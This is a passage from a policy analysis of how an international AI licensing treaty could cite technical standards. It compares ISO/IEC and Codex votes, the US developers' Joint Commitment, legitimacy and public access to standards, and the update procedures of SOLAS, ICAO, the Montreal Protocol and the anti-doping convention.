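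Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a report of the same press conference, distinguishes these two groups, describing the 29 as "led" (牵头) and saying the agency coordinated and promoted the other 49. The total also appears to include unfinished work. One of the examples, a smart-city standard with experts from 16 countries, had only been approved as a project, while two standards on water management had already been published. The figure is therefore a better measure of activity than of China's share of the rules in force.

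At ISO and IEC, the country leading a standard normally supplies the project leader, who organises the drafting, prepares successive versions and works through the comments. A country that brings a first draft can base it on methods its companies already use, and other countries then have to argue for changes. Its companies may face lower costs if those methods stay in the final standard. But the project leader gets no extra vote and is supposed to act for the committee, not for a country, and the draft can still fail if other national bodies dislike it.

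In Fu's one example of influence beyond China, an official from a Chinese standards institute said EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data-quality standard that China led, as an important reference for assessing compliance with AI rules. The official had an obvious interest in emphasising this, and the other committee members had also approved the standard. Still, this is one way a first draft could affect what a foreign regulator expects.

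Neither report names a standard for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The closest is a guideline China developed with several other countries, which covers risks from generative AI such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. The agency calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Fu also mentions the translation of 78 Chinese national standards into 12 languages. This is a separate programme that happens to involve the same number, and translating a national standard does not make it international.

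A treaty party worried about Chinese influence would have the same reason to worry about the United States at Codex. In both cases, a government with money, experts and a strong interest in the subject volunteers for work that others leave undone. China may find it easier to coordinate because the same state agency can organise companies, research institutions and technical bodies. Other governments would probably achieve more by supplying their own experts than by objecting to the project leader's nationality.

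### Could anyone write the tests without the developers?

The case for involving frontier developers is that they know things nobody else does, because they have trained the largest models, seen them fail, and have access to systems the public does not. Without them, a committee might write an expensive and useless standard, such as one that requires a test at a point in training where no usable version of the model exists, or a security measure that does not fit how large computing clusters work.

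Companies can also ignore a standards body that does not meet their needs. Roberts and Ziosi recall that ISO tried to write internet standards but had little success, because support went to newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. They point out that this precedent only partly applies, because AI developers, unlike internet companies, can manage without a common standard. For the same reason, a private body may have less incentive to write a strict safety test.

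Developers also don't have all the expertise. Roberts and Ziosi describe government AI institutes as staffed by highly competent technical teams that are developing methods for evaluating advanced models, though the institutes' ties to ISO and IEC appear weak. Tobacco testing is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since the World Health Organization's laboratory network published its own procedure for intense machine smoking. But even a well-staffed institute needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access to test an unreleased model, whereas public laboratories can buy cigarettes in any shop.

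This is a good argument for requiring developers to give evidence and comment on drafts, but a much weaker one for letting them write the standards or decide what counts as a pass. A developer may be the only one able to explain how often a test gives a false alarm, but public authorities should decide how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one dangerous model.

### The Joint Commitment as an industry-led route

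In the United States, the companies have a larger role than this. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump in late September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking. They also agreed to outside assessments and review by an independent committee of the board.

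The administration announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

The original commitment had no deadlines, but by early December the White House had agreed some with the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The pledges remain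 voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

That is much faster than ISO or Codex could manage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves other questions open. But the standards due in January are internal, so six companies could each write a different set and still keep their promise. A treaty would then have no common document to cite. An external auditor might also only check whether a company had followed its own rules.

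The choice of auditor also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole in the agreement. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements for auditors could bring it business. The question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid a demanding firm. A licensing authority could instead approve or assign auditors itself.

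An industry body could supply the missing common text. By mid-2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had published documents on biosafety thresholds, safety evaluations and incident reporting. Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often work like formal standards in practice, and that the organisations behind them move faster and work more closely with developers than formal standards bodies do. A licensing test could usefully draw on these documents. But if a treaty cited them directly, the companies that needed the licence would also control revisions to its terms. The tobacco companies had less control than that, because national standards bodies had to approve their methods.

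### What could reduce the companies' influence

Funding public-interest experts is the easiest remedy to arrange. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continued grants for academics and people from the Global South, and found few existing examples of such grants. Newcomers take a long time to learn the process, so a grant would have to last several years to be of much use. Some of the money should go to national committees, because they decide how each country votes at ISO and IEC. A few funded experts could catch a weak test before it reached a ballot, but they would still struggle to challenge a company's claims about a model they could not examine.

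Inviting the public to comment is cheaper but achieves less. The US standards agency NIST and the UK's AI Standards Hub have tried to collect wider views on drafts and pass them to the committees. Some civil-society participants doubted that anything short of full membership would give them real influence. But wider membership can delay agreement. Interviewees said that people who attended irregularly reopened points the committee had nearly settled. Longer funding would help with this too, because the same people could keep coming.

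Conflict-of-interest rules could govern the drafting itself. They could require experts to disclose their employers and clients, which would clarify the position of the consultants on the European committee. They could also allow staff of a company that needs a licence to give evidence, but not to lead the project or help decide the pass mark. A treaty cannot impose such rules on ISO, which is not a party to it, but the treaty's parties could refuse to use a standard unless its drafting had met these conditions. The periodic review of body X would be a natural time to check. The rules would also have to cover national committees, or companies could influence the drafting through those instead.

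A separate scientific assessment would probably do the most to prevent another test like the smoking machine. Before a new test became a licence criterion, a panel of scientists with no financial ties to developers would examine whether its results predicted how models behaved in ordinary use. For cigarettes, that would have meant comparing the machine's readings with the smoke people inhaled. JECFA is a partial model, but an AI panel should depend less than JECFA does on companies' own studies. It would need the right to run its own tests on unreleased models, and the treaty could make that access a condition of the licence.

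## Legitimacy, consent and public access

Governments may reject a standard even after a scientific panel has approved it. JECFA, the panel that advises Codex, found three times that people could safely eat small residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner. Codex members still argued about the drug for years before adopting limits for it in 2012, by 69 votes to 67.

### The fight over ractopamine

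Farmers feed ractopamine to pigs and cattle shortly before slaughter. Most veterinary drugs have a withdrawal period in which the animal can clear the drug, but ractopamine has none, according to Lin (2013), *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*. In 1993 JECFA judged that there was too little evidence to set a safe intake. In 2004 it set one of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight a day, or 60 µg for a 60 kg person, relying partly on a manufacturer-sponsored study of the human heart. The draft Codex limit for muscle was 10 µg/kg. American law allowed 30 µg/kg in beef and 50 µg/kg in pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

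The draft reached the last step of the Codex procedure in 2008 and stayed there for four years. University of Reading (2011) reproduces the official record of the July 2011 debate, the fourth in four years. Supporters, including the United States, Brazil, Canada and Australia, argued that JECFA had considered all the data and that ignoring it would set a bad precedent. The United States added that no government would have to let its own farmers use the drug. The EU relied on its own food safety authority, which had found the data insufficient. JECFA's secretariat replied that the authority had reviewed only the published assessment, not the original data.

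China was concerned about residues of the drug in lungs and other organs, which many people there eat. JECFA examined Chinese data in 2010 and estimated that a diet of the standard cuts would contain about half the safe intake of the drug. Lung contained more, but people generally eat it instead of other meat, so JECFA saw no health concern. Some opponents also objected to giving drugs to healthy animals just to make them grow, an objection that residue studies could not resolve. China pointed out that it and the EU produced 70% of the world's pork, so a standard without their support would lack credibility.

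A small group of members from both sides had already failed to find a compromise. In 2011 the United States called for an open vote on the limits. Some delegations accepted the limits but thought that voting on them would damage Codex, so the chair asked members whether they wanted to vote. Members voted 68 to 59 against holding the vote, with 9 abstentions (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

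A year later Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members agreed to secrecy by 92 to 41, decided to proceed by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. If one country had switched sides, the final vote would have been tied. Because the ballot was secret, there is no official list of how each country voted, but most of the main participants had declared their positions. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) named China, Russia, India, Turkey, Iran, Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe among the countries on its side.

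### What importers did afterwards

The EU kept its ban on ractopamine and on meat from treated animals, so winning the vote did not open the market that exporters most wanted. The Council of the European Union (2012) confirmed the ban in October 2012, citing doubts about safety and public concern for animal welfare. An earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), also proposed that exporting countries keep a separate ractopamine-free supply chain for Europe.

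In August 2012, after the Codex vote, Taiwan announced plans to allow residues in imported beef. The vote was probably not the only reason, because the United States had been complaining about Taiwan's ban at the WTO since 2008. Taiwan is a WTO member but could not vote on the limits, because Codex is open only to members of the UN's food and health agencies. The EU had 27 votes and lost, but it did not change its rules.

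### The hormones vote of 1995

The Codex Alimentarius Commission had been through a similar fight over the growth hormones that later led to the WTO dispute between the United States and the EU. According to the report of its 1995 session, Spain, speaking for the EU countries, proposed postponing the decision until after a scientific conference that the Europeans were organising. Members rejected the proposal by 31 to 28 in an open vote, then adopted limits for the hormones by 33 to 29 in a secret ballot, with 7 abstentions. Codex had 138 members in 1991, so fewer than a quarter of the membership voted for a text that acquired legal weight in world trade.

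The United States had requested the secret ballot, and the European observer complained that secrecy contradicted Codex's promises of transparency. By 2012 the two sides had swapped positions on secrecy. Each seems to have preferred whichever method would help it win, so it is hard to take either side's procedural principles entirely at face value.

China also changed sides, voting with the United States against postponement in 1995 but later opposing the ractopamine limits. In the 1995 vote, Ghana, Botswana and Tanzania sided with the United States, and Algeria and Kenya sided with the Europeans, so neither camp consisted only of rich countries.

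### Whether the WTO changed Codex

Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, compares the early Codex to an honourable club of senior food safety officials who set standards by consensus. After 1995, members worked under the threat of trade disputes and turned more often to majority voting. Lin explains that consensus used to be easy because a government that disliked a standard could announce that it would not follow it, and so did not need to block it. Once a standard could affect a WTO case, the same government had good reason to block it at Codex.

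The Codex Alimentarius Commission's minutes contain small signs of this change. At one session after the WTO's creation, some delegations wanted to rename guidelines on food inspection to avoid unexpected consequences at the WTO. The WTO's representative told them the title would probably make no difference. The guidelines passed by 46 votes to 16.

Attendance at Codex meetings also rose after the WTO was created in 1995. Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, counted participants in the reports of more than 850 meetings between 1963 and 2015. The average number of states taking part each year rose from 74 before 1995 to 144 afterwards, and the average number of state delegates rose from 974 to 2,449. These averages cannot establish that the WTO caused the increase, since Codex was also gaining members. Klotz had expected a few central participants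 to become more dominant, but found no clear sign of this. Klotz had also expected Codex to adopt standards faster, but the rate of adoption had been roughly constant since the early 1980s.

The conflict over hormones was also older than the WTO. European governments were already opposing the limits in 1991 (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1991). Supporters of the limits replied that Codex had to stick to science because trade negotiators were about to rely on it. This fits the theory if governments were already preparing for the new rules, but Europe had banned the hormones in the 1980s and might well have fought the limits anyway.

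Most Codex work remained uncontroversial. The session that split over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and over 150 provisions on food additives. The most bitter disputes over drug residues all concerned growth promoters, and members disagreed about whether farmers should use these drugs at all. The WTO connection therefore seems to have made existing disagreements about values much harder to leave unresolved, without turning every technical question into a trade dispute.

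### Would AI standards bodies change in the same way?

A country that dislikes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI (SC 42), can currently ignore it, as countries could with Codex standards before 1995. If a treaty made a licence depend on the standard, governments and developers would have to win the argument in the committee. Some would send more people or try to keep awkward subjects off the agenda.

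States outvoted on a technical standard under an AI licensing treaty would, in one respect, have more at stake than those outvoted at the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The EU lost the Codex vote on ractopamine but could keep its stricter rules. Under a licensing treaty that set a minimum, a state that wanted stricter tests could also keep them, but one that wanted laxer tests would have to change its law. The strongest resistance would probably come from states with frontier developers.

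ISO requires at least two-thirds of votes in favor of a standard and no more than a quarter against. None of the three close Codex votes on growth promoters would have met either condition. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) reports the result of the third vote, which concerned the cattle drug zilpaterol.

| Codex vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Share in favour |
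|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

At ISO, a divided committee would more likely produce nothing, or a text vague enough for everyone to accept. Codex members have also failed to agree, in their case on a draft limit for rBST, a hormone that increases milk production in cows. The draft had been at the final step since 1995, and twenty years later, after a third scientific assessment, members left it there, as reported in DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

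If a treaty uses an undated reference, deadlock in the committee keeps the old edition legally in force. Developers content with the existing tests would need only enough allies to block a revision. A simple majority rule would make blocking harder but would let states impose demanding criteria on one another by a single vote. For a licence criterion, a threshold of around two thirds is probably the better compromise, if the treaty also has a procedure for handling deadlock.

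When Codex considered asking JECFA to assess the drug zilpaterol, the EU and others argued that the work would waste time because they would block consensus whatever the scientists found. Codex went ahead in 2012 after legal advice that the drug met the usual criteria. The same tactic would be especially damaging in AI. Members that expect to dislike a test for dangerous capabilities should not be able to prevent scientists from finding out whether it works.

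### Why an outvoted state should comply

In the earlier example, State A voted against requiring outside evaluators and lost, but an undated reference would still bind it to the requirement. The obvious justification is that State A agreed to the procedure when it joined. According to Büthe, WTO members did the same for future Codex standards.

Advance consent gives the obligation a legal basis, but it is weaker than consent to a known rule. It is more convincing if State A could realistically leave the treaty or opt out of a revision, but few governments would leave the WTO over a standard for a drug in pig feed. The consent of State A's government in one year also does not show that its public would accept a very different criterion ten years later.

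Lin thinks the debate about Codex pays too little attention to procedure. He or she argues that scientists should disclose conflicts of interest and that outsiders should be able to see how a committee reached its decision. Lin also criticises Codex for not clearly defining consensus, which gives committee chairs considerable power. On this view, State A should comply if it had the drafts in time, got an answer to its objections and lost a properly conducted vote. These conditions are reasonable, but someone has to check that they were met. Lin notes that WTO judges do not examine whether Codex followed a fair procedure. A licensing treaty that copied this approach would leave State A with no forum for challenging the procedure.

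Even a perfect procedure would not have ended the ractopamine dispute, because the European Commission argued after the vote that universally applicable standards need universal acceptance. That requirement would let any large state veto a safety rule for everyone.

Others judge a standards body by its results. If outside evaluators catch dangerous models that a company's own staff miss, State A has a weak case for licensing without them. Judging by results works best where the disagreement is factual. JECFA could estimate how much ractopamine a person would eat and compare it with a safe intake, but it could not determine whether leaner pork was worth any risk. AI has no accepted equivalent of the safe intake, so a committee that set a pass mark would be making more of the judgement about acceptable risk itself.

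Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate*, argues that any assessment of Codex must include a comparison with national regulators. Codex looks undemocratic compared with an ideal parliament, but perhaps less so compared with a ministry that consults mainly its own farmers. Pereira overstates how far WTO judges have restricted governments when claiming that they made stricter protection virtually impossible, since the hormones ruling expressly preserved the right to be stricter.

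The comparison between an international committee and a national licensing authority still suits AI well. State A's authority might have a handful of staff and depend on one large developer for its information. It would also license models that could harm people in countries with no say in its decisions. An international committee at least gives those countries a vote. But State A's voters can remove their government and not the committee, so the comparison favours the committee only if its evidence is better or it represents more of the people at risk.

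Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, suggests that what makes an institution legitimate depends partly on which communities have to accept its authority. For a licensing treaty, these would include governments, developers and the public, who are unlikely to want the same thing. Consent is indispensable because State A has no legal duty without it. But for a minimum safety criterion, the comparison with national regulators gives the best reason to override State A's objection, since State A would otherwise be choosing its neighbours' level of risk as well as its own.

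### Constitutional limits on undated references

State A's own constitution may also be an obstacle, since some constitutions restrict how far a legislature can delegate law-making to an outside body. An undated reference lets that body change the law every time it issues a new edition. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set binding hours and wages for the rest. US federal agencies can cite private standards in their regulations, but only in a fixed edition, so adopting each revision requires a new regulatory decision.

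A US appeals court applied similar reasoning to a treaty in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the main treaty on the ozone layer, had decided how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each country could still use for critical purposes. An environmental group claimed that American rules allowed too much. The court held that American judges could not enforce the parties' decision as law, partly because doing so would raise serious constitutional questions about delegation. Revisions by a private body such as ISO would probably face at least as much resistance, since the Montreal decision was made by governments, including the United States.

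Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also accepts undated references only within limits, because the legislature may lose control of its own law. But its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a fast breeder reactor, suggests an alternative. The court upheld a nuclear licensing law that required precautions in line with the current state of science and technology. This open wording let safety requirements follow new knowledge without giving a committee the power to change them. Licensing authorities could use technical standards as evidence but remained responsible for the decision.

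Canada is more permissive. A 2015 statute lets federal regulators incorporate documents as amended from time to time, provided the documents are accessible.

A constitutional obstacle would not excuse State A under international law, since article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from relying on its domestic law to justify a breach. The treaty should therefore let each party choose how to give effect to a new edition and allow time to do so. A state like Canada could use an undated reference, while the United States could adopt each edition by regulation. Revisions would take effect more slowly, but that is better than having a national court refuse to enforce them.

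### Binding standards behind a paywall

Codex publishes its standards free of charge, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of theirs and claim copyright in them. The income helps pay for the standards system. Few people object to paying for a standard while it is voluntary, but people ordinarily expect to be able to read the law without buying it.

The EU's Court of Justice has addressed the problem in cases about harmonised standards, which are written by European standards bodies. Meeting such a standard creates a presumption of conformity with EU law. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre and the builder blamed the crushed rock underneath, which contained pyrite and had swelled. In answer to an Irish court, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the European standard for such rock, because a harmonised standard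 forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The Commission requests the standard and supervises the process, and publishing its reference in the Official Journal gives it legal effects.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, used this reasoning to ask the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards body's commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to check what the law requires of a product.

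The court decided that the Commission could not refuse these requests, but it did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to publish them all. Because many European standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts, the ruling also threatened income outside Europe. In late 2024 ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court to protect those texts from disclosure. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that it was fair use for Public.Resource.Org to post standards online without payment if they were part of the law.

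The problem would be more serious under a licensing treaty, because following a European harmonised standard is usually optional, whereas a developer could not lawfully train without meeting the licence criteria. The cost of a copy would be trivial for a frontier developer but would matter more to journalists, academics and small public-interest groups that wanted to check whether an authority was applying the criteria properly.

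The parties could pay the standards body for the right to publish every edition the treaty cites. They could also choose a body whose standards are already free, or copy the binding requirements into an annex, which would then need updating. Paying is probably simplest, as there would be few standards. If ISO or IEC refused to sell these rights, that would be a good reason to choose another body. Free access need not extend to secret test questions.

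### What developing countries gain and lose

An international standard saves a poor country from doing all the technical work itself. It can use JECFA's assessments without employing its own toxicologists, and at Codex its vote counts as much as that of the United States. A licensing treaty could offer similar benefits. A country with no frontier developers would pay little in compliance costs and would benefit if stricter tests elsewhere kept dangerous models from reaching it.

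To take part in setting an international standard, a country first has to get its delegates to the meeting. In 1991, 77 of the 138 members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, attended its session. The Commission's budget had no money to help developing countries attend, and the Commission could only hope to find it elsewhere. In 1995 it asked its secretariat to look into a trust fund, and by 2011 it was discussing a mid-term review of one. In 2012, 144 of 185 member countries attended. The fund may explain some of that increase, but Codex standards had also become more important, which gave governments their own reason to attend.

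Countries with equal votes in Codex also send delegations of very different sizes. USDA lists 24 people in the 2012 American delegation, including eight from outside government. The session had 580 participants from 144 countries and 36 organisations, an average of about three each. Klotz found that the gap between large and small delegations had widened considerably, especially after 1995. The ten states most central to Codex over the whole period were the United States, Canada, Australia and seven European countries.

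A lone delegate can vote but cannot sit in several working groups at once. Pereira points out that committees settle most controversial issues before a standard reaches the Commission, so a country that can afford to attend only the final session arrives too late to change much. Lin cites the legal scholar Michael Livermore's work on the same gap in resources and expertise.

Developing countries mattered in the close votes. Ghana's request started the voting in 2012, and two African votes the other way could have changed the result. But countries whose votes are sought don't necessarily help write the text, and a poor country may risk losing trade or aid if it votes against a powerful partner. A secret ballot offers some protection from this pressure, though it also prevents citizens from finding out how their government voted.

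AI could be harder for these countries than food. Most governments know something about food because every country has farmers and food inspectors, but very few have staff who have tested a frontier model. The treaty's budget should pay for delegates from poorer members to attend the drafting committees as well as the final vote, and for shared, independent technical advice. Otherwise these members may bear the risks of models that other countries license under criteria they had a formal right to shape but no practical way to influence.

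## How referenced standards are updated

A new edition of a standard changes what developers must do only after three steps: the standards body writes the edition, the edition becomes binding on the treaty parties, and national licensing authorities apply it. The wording of the reference clause affects only how long the second step takes, and that step is often not the slowest.

### How long drafting takes

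When an ISO committee starts a project, it chooses a track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication. After publication, national bodies review the standard at least every five years and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If they vote to revise, drafting starts then. A standard published in January 2028 could come up for review in January 2033, and a replacement on the 36-month track would appear in January 2036. A committee can start a revision earlier, and one responsible for AI tests presumably would, but no rule requires it to.

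Under Codex's procedural rules, a new standard should not normally take more than five years, but contested ones take longer. Members adopted limits for ractopamine eight years after JECFA had set a safe intake, and limits for zilpaterol eleven years after they agreed to have JECFA assess it. Most Codex texts are less controversial than these, but a test that determines whether a company may train its next model would probably be at least as controversial, so 36 months may be optimistic.

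Updates are quicker in aviation, where ICAO typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, although it maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Governments have long kept a treaty's technical details in separate rules that they can change without renegotiating the treaty itself. *Methods to Expedite Environment Protection* (Contini and Sand, 1972) gives the telegraph convention of 1875 as an early example. The method worked so well that the convention itself needed no diplomatic revision until 1932.

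The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, uses tacit acceptance, in which a government that stays silent accepts the change. Article VIII, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (acts.co.za, 1951) reproduces in full, sets out the steps. A proposal must circulate for six months before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to the convention can take part, including those outside IMO. Two thirds of the parties present and voting must support the amendment, and at least a third of all parties must be present.

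Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period ends. By default, an amendment therefore takes effect 30 months after the objection period begins, and the shortest possible time is 18 months. This procedure covers most of the technical annex, but changes to the articles need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

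A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but governments that accepted the amendment need not honour its ship certificates on matters the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, during which the others must still honour its certificates.

IMO often takes longer than the treaty requires. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) groups amendments into four-year cycles, the first ending on 1 January 2020. An amendment adopted less than 18 months before the end of a cycle normally waits until the end of the next one to enter into force. One adopted in July 2018 would have waited until January 2024, about five and a half years. Four amendments from 2011 to 2013, before IMO brought back the cycle, took 18 to 20 months, according to the UK government's *Amendments to the International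 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020). The change covered by IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation II-1/12* (2020) took about 38 months, though governments could choose to apply it sooner.

The tonnage rule would need to be adapted carefully for an AI treaty, because frontier training is even more concentrated than shipping tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so they could block a SOLAS amendment with little help from other states. If objections from states with half of all frontier training could stop a revision, the two states in the earlier example, which together have 70% of it, could veto every new test.

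### Notified differences in aviation

Updates take effect much sooner under the Chicago Convention. ICAO's Council, which has 36 member states, adopts a new or amended annex by a two-thirds vote. Under article 90, the annex takes effect three months after the Council sends it to governments, unless the Council sets a longer period or a majority of the parties (97 of ICAO's 193 member states) disapprove. States usually have more than three months before they must apply the change, because the Council sets a later date for that.

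States accept this speed partly because article 38 lets them depart from a standard. According to the Philippine Judiciary's copy of the convention, a state that finds a standard "impracticable", or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference. For an amendment, it must do so within 60 days of adoption. ICAO then informs every other state. A state that follows this procedure can keep a weaker rule without breaking the convention.

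Under article 33, however, other countries are obliged to recognise a country's licences only if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A pilot who falls short of the standard carries a licence that lists each shortcoming and may fly internationally only with the permission of the countries on the route.

### Ozone adjustments that bind dissenters

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can use an adjustment to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already controls, or an amendment to add a new chemical. Unlike an amendment, an adjustment needs no ratification and binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

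Article 2(9) compensates for this with a demanding vote. According to Pick-upau's *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must circulate proposals six months before the meeting, and the parties may vote only after exhausting all efforts at consensus. Adoption then requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. At first, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A later amendment, which appears in a UNEP text, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities among states that host frontier developers and among states that do not, so that neither group could impose tests on the other.

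Adjustments take effect six months after the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies the parties, as the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* explains. Including the time needed to send the notice, the process takes about eight months. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records a set agreed in London on 29 June 1990 that took effect on 7 March 1991. At the same meeting, the parties also agreed an amendment adding new chemicals, which did not enter into force until August 1992, 25 months after the meeting, and then only for the states that had ratified it. Adjustments adopted in December 1995 also took about eight months, entering into force for all parties in August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

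In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to one it had opposed. The procedure also covers only chemicals already on the list. An AI treaty could let the parties tighten a test for a listed danger by adjustment but require an amendment for a new kind of danger. That would reassure states about what they were signing, but the most urgent revision might concern an unlisted danger.

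### A private foundation's doping list

UNESCO's anti-doping convention incorporates text from a private body, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation under Swiss law. The treaty, published by the UK government as *International Convention Against Doping In Sport* (2006), makes two WADA documents binding: the Prohibited List of substances and methods, and the standards for medical exemptions. WADA's main rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, is appended for information only, but states commit themselves to its principles.

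When WADA changes the list, UNESCO sends the change to all parties as a proposed amendment. They have 45 days to object, and the amendment passes unless two thirds of them do. UNESCO then notifies them of the approval, and the change takes effect 45 days later, except for any state that has refused it. The old list continues to bind that state. In a treaty with 60 parties, 39 governments could object and still fail to stop the revision, but each could refuse to be bound by it.

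WADA approved the 2026 list on 11 September 2025 (WADA, 2025). The parties approved it on 15 November, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 112 days after WADA approved it. *Internationaal Verdrag tegen doping in de sport* (2026), published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, records that the change took effect for all parties, so apparently no government opted out.

This is the best evidence that states will let a private body revise binding text every year. But they have less at stake in a list of banned drugs, which mostly restricts athletes, than they would in a licence criterion that could halt a leading company's work. They also kept the Code itself out of the binding part.

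### Which way to treat states that disagree

| Treaty | Who adopts a revision | What can stop it afterwards | Time to take effect | A state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | Two thirds of parties voting | Objections from over a third of parties, or from half of world tonnage | 30 months by default, 18 at least | Can object and stay out |
| Chicago Convention | Two thirds of ICAO's Council | Disapproval by a majority of parties | About 3 months at least | Can notify a difference |
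| Montreal Protocol | All parties by consensus, or a two-thirds vote with two separate majorities | Nothing | About 8 months | Must comply or withdraw |
| Anti-doping convention | WADA | Objections from two thirds of parties | About 3 to 4 months | Can refuse the change |

Opt-outs do limited harm in shipping and aviation because a foreign port or airport can turn away a ship or pilot that does not meet the standard. Other states could similarly bar sales of an AI model licensed under weaker rules, which would matter to a developer that wanted foreign customers. Barring sales would not help if thieves stole the model's weights, or if the model did harm in a country where no one had bought access to it.

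An AI treaty therefore has good reason to copy the ozone rule for its minimum tests. But states with frontier developers might refuse to join on those terms, and a strict treaty without them would achieve little. SOLAS's one-year exemption looks like a reasonable concession, since it gives a reluctant state time without letting it stay on the old tests indefinitely. A permanent opt-out would be much harder to justify for a test of dangerous capabilities than for the format of a safety report.

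All the fast procedures also reduce the role of parliaments. Binder observes that when treaty parties update obligations through regular meetings, responsibility moves from legislatures to governments. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament about the 2026 doping list on 23 April 2026, nearly four months after it took effect (Tweede Kamer, *Ter kennisneming voorgelegde Verdragen*, 2026). The British government presented the four SOLAS amendments from 2011 to 2013 to Parliament in July 2020, more than five years after the last of them entered into force. A licensing treaty could require governments to inform their legislatures when the standards body publishes a draft, while ministers can still object.

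### Adding up the delay

Suppose the standards body takes 36 months to write a new edition and each state takes 6 months to put it into its licences. The treaty's timetable adds 30 months if it follows the SOLAS default and 3 months if it follows the shortest aviation timetable. An undated reference adds no time, because the new edition binds the parties on publication.

| Procedure | Drafting | Treaty | National | Total in months | Drafting as a share of the total |
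|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS-style | 36 | 30 | 6 | 72 | 50% |
| Aviation-style | 36 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 80% |
| Undated reference | 36 | 0 | 6 | 42 | 86% |

Moving from the SOLAS procedure to the aviation one saves 27 months. Using an undated reference instead saves only another 3. After that, drafting is the bottleneck, and the treaty's wording cannot shorten it. Halving the drafting time would save 18 months in every row.

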